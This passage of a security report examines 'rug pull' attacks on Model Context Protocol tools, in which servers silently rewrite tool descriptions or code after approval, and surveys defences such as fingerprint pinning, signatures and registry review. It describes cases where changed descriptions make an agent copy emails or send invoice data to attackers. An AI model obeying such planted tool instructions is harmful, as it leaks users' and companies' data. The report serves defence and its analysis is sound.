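Fogel's team at Pillar Security triggered the change with three harmless requests and found the same logic in the server's public source code. A reviewer could have found the counter and the hidden instructions by reading that code, but the tool list or one or two test calls would have shown only an ordinary text utility. The July 2026 specification forbids servers from changing their tool list as a side effect of other requests, but a hostile operator has no reason to obey it.

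The attacker tried to spread the server through 23 pull requests (proposed changes to other people's projects on GitHub). All 23 came from one account within 74 minutes on 10 August. Seventeen added the server's remote address to a project's configuration, four added a hidden local script, and two submitted the server to directories or lists. When Fogel reviewed them, the projects had closed 19 and merged none. Fogel doesn't report any stolen credentials, so the case shows that someone attempted this kind of attack on real projects, but not that it succeeded.

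### How often tools change for honest reasons

Tools change often, so a host cannot reasonably treat every change to an approved tool as an emergency. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on servers that change over time, compared the tools in servers' initial and latest versions. Developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and deprecated another 22.1%.

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the official MCP Registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1% (21% of the whole registry) had changed their registry description, packages or remote addresses. In 40.6% of the multi-version servers, at least one change was silent, meaning that the description or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same.

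The most worrying change was a move of a server's remote address to a different host. Kraishan found that 370 servers (4.2% of those with several versions) had done this while keeping their registry name. Most of these were probably routine migrations, as Kraishan says, but users cannot tell from the registry whether a move was a migration or a takeover. If the server is already installed, an agent application that looks up the address again will connect to the new host, while one that saved the old address will keep using it, even if the supplier has since given it up.

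Abandoned addresses may be common. *MCPEvol-Bench* found that the share of remote servers that were available fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. If a supplier lets its domain expire, someone else can buy it and receive calls from any host that still has the old address.

Registry data can't show how often the text that reaches the model changes, because the registry doesn't store tool definitions. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026), which tracked the registry over 89 days in 2026, has the same limitation. It found that about 11.9% of entries changed in some way within 30 days, and 3.3% changed their description, a summary of at most 100 characters. Three-quarters of the servers observed repeatedly never changed, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes.

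### How pinning works

Invariant Labs recommended pinning when it first described rug pulls. The protection pinning gives depends on how the host takes and compares the fingerprints.

1. **Fetch the complete definition.** It should include the name, description, input schema and annotations, because an attacker could put new instructions in any field that the fingerprint omits. If the host also loads a server's prompts, they need fingerprints too. Fogel's team saw the hidden instructions in a reply to a request for a prompt.

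2. **Put it in a standard form.** A server can send the same definition with its fields in a different order:

```
{"name": "send_email", "description": "Sends an email."}
{"description": "Sends an email.", "name": "send_email"}
```

These lines mean the same thing but would produce different fingerprints. The host should therefore sort the fields and remove optional spacing between them, but leave the text inside each field unchanged. If it removed invisible characters before taking the fingerprint, for example, an attacker could add some without causing a mismatch.

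3. **Hash the result.** A hash function turns text of any length into a short value. With SHA-256, a widely used function, changing one letter produces a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same value.

4. **Store the hash with the approved text.** The hash shows that something has changed but not what. The host needs the original text to show the user the difference, and the record should also include who approved it and when.

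5. **Compare at every listing.** The host should do this before it gives any of the new text to the model. A tool that wasn't on the approved list counts as a mismatch, even if all the old tools still match.

6. **Withhold a tool that doesn't match.** The host has to keep the new definition out of the context as well as refuse calls to the tool, because a shadowing description works without a call. It can then show a reviewer the old and new text side by side.

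Every program that fingerprints a tool has to put the text into the same standard form before hashing it. Bharti found this out when rechecking a scanner's stored verdicts. The scanner had removed leading and trailing spaces from each description before hashing it, but Bharti's check hashed the original text, so 34 of 781 checks falsely reported a changed description. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, servers should now return their tools in a fixed order, but a host doesn't need to rely on this if it hashes each tool separately.

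The program that makes the comparison also matters. *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a working system at Workloft, a small company, that requests the tool list from every server once a day, compares SHA-256 hashes, and sends an alert if a tool is new, changed or missing. It detected a simulated rug pull. But a server could change its text just after the scan and affect agents for almost a day. A server like productivity-suite, which counts calls for each client, might never show the scanner its hidden text, because the scanner only requests lists. A host avoids both problems if it compares the list it is about to give the model.

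### Which changes a fingerprint catches

A fingerprint of the definition detects new text but not new behaviour. For a server that runs locally, a company can also pin the package, by fixing its version and storing a hash of its files. The table shows what each fingerprint would detect:

| Change | Fingerprint of the definition | Fingerprint of the package | Other useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
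| New description or schema | Detects it | Detects it only if the package's files changed | None needed if the host compares every listing |
| New code behind the same description | Misses it | Detects it on a local server | For a remote server, compare what it does with what the user requested |
| New remote address | Misses it | Misses it | Compare the address with the approved one |
| New operator at the same address | Misses it | Misses it | Ask the supplier for notice of any sale or transfer |

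Checking a fingerprint of the tool definition would have stopped the WhatsApp attack and the part of Deadbugz that changed tool descriptions. Checking a fingerprint of the package would have blocked an update from postmark-mcp 1.0.15 to 1.0.16. To fix its flaw, Cursor had to compare the whole configuration entry, a check it added in version 1.3.

A package fingerprint also has to cover the packages the server depends on. Acharya and Gupta list a threat in which an attacker compromises a dependency without touching the server's own code. If the installer fetches the latest version of each dependency, two installations of the same server release can run different code.

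The fingerprints available to a user don't cover the code on a remote server. The operator could copy every email that passes through, as postmark-mcp did, and the host would receive the same definition and confirmation as before. The user has to rely on the supplier, limit what the agent sends, or look for signs of the change elsewhere. For example, Koi Security advised postmark-mcp users to search their email logs for copies sent to the developer's domain.

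Acharya and Gupta also describe a version rollback, in which a server returns to an older version with known flaws. A host detects this if it accepts only the fingerprint it approved most recently, but not if it accepts any fingerprint it has ever approved.

### When the first approved version is already harmful

Pinning preserves whatever the user approved. If the first definition is already poisoned, the host will store its fingerprint and accept the definition every time. Alfred and Bob acknowledge that their own scanner has this limit.

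Pinning a package can also preserve malicious code. Someone who first installed postmark-mcp on 18 September 2025 would have received version 1.0.16, which contained a backdoor. Pinning that version would have kept the backdoor even if the developer had later removed it. A company that pins packages therefore also has to check its installed versions against public records of malicious software, such as OSV's.

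Productivity-suite's first tool definitions were harmless, but its code contained from the start the harmful instructions it would return later. Because the same code changed the definitions after the third call, pinning the package would not have prevented the change, but pinning the definitions would have caught it.

Waiting before installing new package releases can help. Public records listed postmark-mcp as malicious nine days after version 1.0.16 appeared, so a company that waited two weeks before each install would have avoided it. Waiting works only if someone else finds the problem in the meantime, and it delays security fixes as well as attacks. It also doesn't work for remote servers, because the operator decides when a new version takes effect.

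### Why frequent updates wear down reviewers

Someone has to decide what to do about each mismatch, and nearly all of them will come from honest changes. Kraishan's scanner found no openly poisoned descriptions in the source code of 14,353 servers, although it could have missed disguised ones. Someone who has approved a hundred harmless updates is likely to read the next one less carefully.

Bharti's figures give a rough idea of the workload. Suppose a company uses 20 servers, and each has a 3.3% chance of changing its description in a given month. If the changes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.967^20, or about 49%. At 11.9%, the rate for any change to a registry entry, the chance is about 92%. Tool definitions are longer than registry summaries and a server can have dozens of them, so the number of mismatches could be higher.

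Because a small share of servers accounts for most of the changes, an average company might receive most of its alerts from one or two suppliers. One server in Kraishan's data had 1,159 published versions, too many for anyone to review individually. A company can replace such a server or ask the supplier for a release that changes less often.

For local packages, a company can also pin the versions and review updates together once a month. Reviewers then see fewer prompts and have more reason to read each one. Urgent security fixes need a faster process.

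Showing only the changed text makes each review quicker, but it can hide how much a tool has changed over several updates. Acharya and Gupta describe a server that expands a tool's capabilities gradually, with each step too small to cause concern. For example, a tool might first read one folder, then read all folders, then send the results to a web address it is given. A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one may approve every step. The host should therefore also show all changes since the last version that someone reviewed in full.

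Reviewing only the servers with a history of frequent changes misses most of those that later change their registry descriptions. Bharti ranked servers by their past changes and checked the top 5%. Among servers already in the registry, this found only about 20% of those that went on to change their descriptions, because most had no earlier change to rank them by. Bharti recommends checking a description whenever its hash changes and periodically checking the full catalogue. Comparing hashes takes almost no computation, so a host has no reason to skip servers that rarely change.

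### What a signed definition proves

A fingerprint can show that a definition has changed, but not who changed it. Several proposals add digital signatures to identify who did. According to Acharya and Gupta, one of these proposals, ETDI, adds cryptographic identity checks to tool definitions and also uses OAuth, a standard for giving programs limited access to an account.

In a typical signature scheme, the supplier signs a tool's definition with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which the host uses to check the signature. If the check succeeds, someone with the private key signed exactly that definition. The check fails if anyone alters the definition after it is signed.

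Unlike a fingerprint alone, a signature lets the host tell that a definition did not come from the supplier if a shared gateway or an intruder altered it on the way. A signature can also help with the first approval. If hosts had required a signature made with Postmark's key, the copied package would have failed the check because its developer did not have that key.

If the signed text includes a version number, the host can also refuse any version older than the one it has. Without such a rule, an attacker could send an old definition with a known flaw, and its original signature would still be valid.

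But a signature doesn't show that the text is harmless, or that the code does what the text describes. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed version 1.0.16 with the same key as the earlier releases. The operator of productivity-suite could have signed both its harmless and its harmful descriptions. Acharya and Gupta also cite a proposal by Jamshidi and colleagues that combines signed tool lists with a language model that examines what the descriptions mean.

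A host could make users less safe if it accepted every correctly signed update without asking them. This would remove many alerts about legitimate updates, but it would also let through any rug pull by the supplier or by someone who had stolen the supplier's key. The host has good reason to send correctly signed updates to a reviewer and immediately reject any with a missing or invalid signature.

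### Why a server's own notices are not a safeguard

Change notices and cache lifetimes help an honest server operator keep users up to date. Neither protects users against a dishonest operator, because the operator decides whether to send a notice and sets the cache lifetime.

A change notice can even help an attacker. If the host automatically refreshes the tool list in response, the poisoned text can reach the model sooner. Productivity-suite declared that it supported these notices.

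A long cache lifetime can delay when a harmful new description reaches the client, but it doesn't delay a change to the tool's code. Requesting the tool list more often wouldn't reveal a code change if the description stayed the same.

A host that compares fingerprints at every listing doesn't have to rely on the server to report changes honestly. New definitions can reach the model only after the host fetches them, so the host can always check them first, whether the fetch followed a notice, an expired lifetime or a restart.

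### Approving the whole set again

Pinning usually checks a single tool, but a change to one tool can affect how the agent uses all the others. In the WhatsApp attack, the user's approval of the trusted server became unreliable because another tool's description had changed.

The way tools interact suggests that an approval should cover the whole set of tools, though this is an inference and not an experimental finding. A joint test covers only one collection of tool definitions, the D in next call = M(r, h, D). If any definition changes or the user adds one, the test results no longer apply to the agent the user is running. The same is true if a new model version or host setting changes M.

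A host could store a fingerprint of the whole setup by hashing a sorted list of all the tools' fingerprints, their package versions and addresses, the model version, the host version and the permissions. If this fingerprint changes, the approval for the set is due for review. The host would still need the individual records to tell what changed.

The obvious objection is the workload. With 20 servers, a company might have to approve the set again nearly every month, and repeating every test each time would be impractical. But a reviewer can match the work to the change:

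| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A tool's description or schema | Read the new text alongside the other definitions, and rerun the joint tests on tasks that use the trusted tools |
| A local tool's code | Check what the tool can now read, change or send, and whether this creates a harmful combination |
| A server's address or operator | Decide whether to trust the new operator with the data the agent sends |
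| A new tool | All of the checks above |
| A removed tool | Check whether another tool relied on it, or could now take over its work in a riskier way |
| The model or host version | Rerun the joint tests with the same tools |

Limits that the host enforces can reduce the work further. For example, if the host allows email only to recipients the user has named, a changed description in a charting tool can't redirect a message, so the reviewer doesn't have to test for that again. The reviewer still has to confirm that the new version doesn't add a way around the limit, such as a tool that sends data by another route.

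If the host finds a mismatch before the model reads the new text, it can withhold the changed tool and, if the task doesn't depend on it, let the agent continue with the others. If the model has already read the text, disconnecting the server isn't enough, because its instructions may still be in the conversation. The user should end the session, and save its logs before deleting anything, as Fogel advises in the Deadbugz case. The logs may show which trusted tools the agent called after the description changed, and what it sent through them.

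## Who is responsible for catching a harmful tool

Reading definitions, testing tools together and comparing fingerprints all take work, and the organisations that could do it disagree about whose job it is. Rostamzadeh and colleagues propose placing each defence at the earliest point where someone has enough information and authority to stop the attack, with a second point as a fallback. Six groups could act:

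| Who | What they can see | What they can block |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol authors | The rules for messages, but no actual installation | Nothing directly, though they can write checks into the standard |
| Registries and directories | The tools that suppliers submit | A listing, and in some cases an update |
| Framework makers, who publish code for building agents | How their code handles a tool list, but not which tools a developer will connect | Changed or suspicious definitions, if they build in a check |
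| Host makers | Through the running host, every definition, the user's request and each call | Text before the model reads it, and calls before they go out |
| Model developers | The text that hosts send to their models | Calls that they train the model to refuse |
| The installing organisation | Its suppliers, its data and the reason for each tool | Servers, accounts and network connections |

### What follows from the host's position

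Only the host has the full set of installed tools along with the user's request and the model's tool calls, so any check on the full set has to run in the host or use a tool list exported from it. A registry could review both tools in Invariant Labs' email demonstration without knowing that anyone had installed them together.

A company that serves a model over the internet receives much of the same text with each request. But it may not know which supplier wrote which description, what the user originally approved, or which tools the host has installed but not loaded.

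The host can't catch every harmful tool either. It can't inspect the code on a remote server or detect that a supplier has sold its domain. It also can't detect tools in another host, so if a coding agent and an office assistant share a folder, neither host has a full list of the tools that can affect each other through that folder.

Host makers release their software before they know what a user will install. They can build the comparison and the approval screen, but someone at the organisation has to decide what to approve. A company that builds its own agent with a framework is its own host maker, so it is responsible for any check left to the host.

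### Five reports, all rejected

Before publishing their study, Shaikh and Montaruli reported five problems to four organisations: one to the maintainers of MCP's software development kit (SDK), two to LangChain, one to Microsoft about its AutoGen framework, and one to deepset, which makes the Haystack framework. All five reports were unsuccessful, for three main reasons.

**The host should review calls.** The SDK maintainers answered a report about rug pulls by saying that the protection is "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". They are right about notifications, and they have a good reason to give this job to the host: the SDK carries messages between a client and a server, and cannot check whether a recipient is the one the user named. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* adds that a malicious local server can already run code on the user's machine,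 and that the SDK does not defend against this.

An email tool may be safe when the user installs it and become harmful later because its supplier turns hostile. If a new description leads the model to change the recipient, a careful user who sees the full call can catch the change. But the call looks normal if new code adds a hidden copy after the call has left the host, as in postmark-mcp. Reviewing calls therefore can't replace checking definitions and packages.

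The Model Context Protocol (2026) rules for tools recommend human review but do not require it. The project's Security Interest Group leaves step-by-step hardening guides to the makers of individual hosts, according to its charter.

LangChain replied to one report that its library should pass on information exactly as the server supplies it, and that it was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". There is a practical case for this. A host needs the exact text to compute a reliable fingerprint, and a library that blocked suspicious descriptions would impose its false alarms on every developer who used it.

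But a library can detect a change without altering anything. It could pass on the new description with a warning that it has changed, and let the host decide what to do. In the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli tested, the agent requests the tool list at most once per session, so the comparison would take almost no time. LangChain's argument is a good reason not to filter descriptions, but it doesn't apply to reporting that one has changed.

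The second LangChain report concerned a function that silently skipped checking inputs against the schemas of MCP tools. LangChain closed the report, saying the function was working as intended. Checking inputs would give limited protection against a rug pull, because a hostile server can rewrite its own schema to request more data. Having the host check inputs against the schema the user had approved would help more.

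**Microsoft and deepset treat connected servers as trusted.** Microsoft replied that "the attacker must already control the MCP server" and that AutoGen's documentation describes servers as trusted. In *Source code for autogen_ext.tools.mcp._workbench*, Microsoft warns developers to connect only to trusted servers, especially when the server is local, because local servers run commands on the developer's machine. deepset called the behaviour "trusted configuration behavior rather than a framework vulnerability" and expects users to vet a server as they would any other outside service, but it agreed to make its documentation clearer.

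This position is strongest for local servers, because a malicious program running on the user's machine is a serious problem however the framework handles its description. CrewAI, another framework maker, gives similar advice and explains that just listing a malicious server's tools can compromise an agent.

The argument is weaker for remote servers. An attacker who controls a remote weather server doesn't thereby have access to the user's mailbox, but can gain it by shadowing the mail tool. deepset's comparison with other outside services is also limited. Existing programs behave the same after an ordinary service rewrites its documentation, but an agent may act on a rewritten tool description the next time it loads the tool.

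The main weakness of the advice to "connect only to trusted servers" is that a tool that was trustworthy when installed can later become harmful. A user who vetted the server made a reasonable decision at the time, but the advice doesn't help them recognize when the server is no longer trustworthy. A framework that discards the tool's old definition makes the change harder to detect.

Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that no layer takes responsibility for agent security. Their five reports support a narrower conclusion, that the SDK maintainers and three framework makers don't consider these problems flaws in their own code. None of the reports was about a finished host such as Cursor, although the SDK maintainers pointed to hosts in their reply. Cursor's maker did accept responsibility for one kind of change in 2025, when it fixed a flaw that let an attacker swap an approved server's command.

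### Microsoft's own warning

On 30 June 2026, Microsoft (2026) warned about the kind of change that its reply on AutoGen left to users. Its example is a finance team's agent with three tools: a list of approved vendors, an email connector, and an outside service that checks vendors' bank details. The team's service owner approves the outside service, but nobody does a separate security review.

Later, an update to that server changes the tool's description but not its name or the summary users see. The new text directs the agent to collect the last 30 unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to its next call, supposedly to help detect fraud. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent sends the invoice data to the attacker along with the normal request. The analyst gets a plausible answer, and the default settings may not raise an alert.

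Microsoft says attackers used these techniques against enterprise agents in 2026, but names no affected organisation. It advises companies to treat tool descriptions like system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and to review changes to them just as carefully.

Microsoft says in the warning that the attack doesn't exploit a vulnerability in Copilot, its assistant, just as it declined in the AutoGen reply to treat the reported behaviour as a vulnerability in AutoGen. But the reply relies on the developer to choose a trusted server, while the warning shows how approval of a server can fail. A developer who follows both pieces of advice has to choose trusted servers and also build or buy a way to review changes to them.

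### What the NSA recommends

The US National Security Agency (NSA) published guidance on MCP in May 2026 for organisations that use it in important systems. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) covers the main problems of cross-tool interference:

- **Tool descriptions:** It cites Invariant Labs' WhatsApp attack as a case of harm through a tool description.
- **Changes:** It warns that a server the user already trusts can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without a new approval, and that users often don't know about the change.
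- **Trust between servers:** It points out that servers with no direct connection can still receive each other's information through the client.

The guidance differs from Microsoft's and deepset's replies on trust. It advises organisations to treat every tool's output as untrusted input to the next step, even if the tool has passed a review. It also recommends separate trust zones. A company might group public tools, such as weather services, with public data and keep them apart from tools that handle health records. This is a simple rule for which tools may run together, although some useful tasks will need tools from more than one zone.

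Other recommendations concern the damage a harmful tool can do. Organisations should run servers locally when they process private data, send outgoing traffic through a filter, and log the exact inputs of every call. They should also keep an inventory of all their tools with version and patch histories.

The NSA identifies silent changes to tool descriptions as a problem, but doesn't recommend pinning definitions or asking for approval again when they change. An inventory of version numbers would miss a remote server that rewrites a description without announcing a new version. The NSA also doesn't recommend testing a set of tools together. In its press release, the NSA (2026) says nobody can fix these risks at a single interface or endpoint, which is a good reason to combine its advice with checks in the host.

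### What registries and directories review

The official MCP Registry does no security scanning of its own and keeps listing servers with known vulnerabilities, according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*. When the maintainers remove a server, they usually mark its entry as deleted, and each marketplace that copied the entry decides whether to drop it. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* says hosts should get their listings from these marketplaces instead of directly from the registry. The registry stores no tool definitions, so it cannot review how tools work together.

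OpenAI reviews more before it lists a plugin for ChatGPT. The developer has to verify their identity and let OpenAI scan the server's tools, according to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*. The developer also supplies five test cases in which the plugin should work and three in which it should not act, as OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* explains.

After publication, OpenAI scans each server daily. If a tool's definition has changed, ChatGPT keeps using the old one until the new one passes automated checks. This is a form of pinning, and it should stop a poisoned update that the checks detect. An update that passes goes live without a new submission. If an update fails, the review team looks at it only if the developer appeals.

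OpenAI's earlier, stricter guidelines, as quoted in the forum post *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*, locked tool names, signatures and descriptions after publication and required a new review for any change. A reply to jbrodriguez in *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin* confirms that even a small change to one description required a new submission. The current process gets corrections to users faster, but it relies more on automated checks to recognise harmful text.

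OpenAI keeps a copy of a tool's definition but not of the server code behind it, so a supplier can immediately change what the tool does by deploying new code. Developers can't move a published server to a different host through an ordinary update, which gives some protection against a changed address.

OpenAI evaluates each changed tool independently, and its submission guides don't describe any testing with other suppliers' plugins installed. Two updates could therefore each pass review and still be harmful together.

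Anthropic's policy for its Claude directory forbids tool descriptions that interfere with Claude's calls to other tools, direct Claude to use software the user didn't request, contain hidden instructions, or conflict with other software in the directory. These rules ban the kind of text used in the email demonstration without requiring anyone to test every combination of tools. They work like the conditions in assume-guarantee reasoning, but only if reviewers can recognise a violation and the descriptions don't change after review.

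The directory has both verified and community connectors, and Anthropic states that verification is not a security audit. Claude can suggest connectors during a conversation, so a user may add one mid-task without considering what else is installed. Under Anthropic's submission terms, developers agree to maintain their connectors' security and respond promptly to problems. This helps when a developer is honest, but it does not protect users from one who turns hostile.

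Docker (2025) ties each server it builds for its MCP catalogue to a specific commit, a recorded version of the source code. A company can then find out exactly which code it is running, but it still has to decide whether that code is safe alongside its other tools.

### How to divide the work

Shaikh and Montaruli suggest a defence for each layer. They want the protocol to label text as description or instruction, so that hosts can treat the two differently. The label would have the same weakness as annotations, because a hostile server could label its instructions as a description. Their proposal that clients store fingerprints and warn of changes is stronger, since it doesn't depend on the server labelling its text truthfully.

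Kale (2026) writes in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the July 2026 specification leaves more of the work to those who build and run agents. Kale argues that because the protocol no longer has sessions, companies need to check every request instead of relying on a check at the start of a session.

Given what each group can see, a reasonable division would be:

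| Task | Who is best placed to do it | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Compare definitions before the model reads them | Host maker | A gateway that the organisation runs between the host and its servers |
| Check a new release's code | Registry or directory | The organisation, for packages it runs itself |
| Refuse instructions hidden in tool text | Model developer | Host limits on recipients and other inputs |
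| Decide which tools may run together | The organisation, using the host's full list | Separate sessions for tools that nobody has assessed together |

The fallbacks are weaker. A gateway can compare the tool definitions that pass through it, but it doesn't have access to the user's request or the host's built-in tools. An organisation also can't treat a model's resistance to prompt injection as a contractual promise because, according to Shaikh and Montaruli, no model provider offers a service guarantee against such attacks.

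Microsoft recommends a documented owner for every third-party server. But if each owner reviews only one server, nobody is responsible for how the servers affect each other, so the organisation also needs an owner for the whole installation. This person needs access to the host's full tool list and the authority to hold back an update or disconnect a server.
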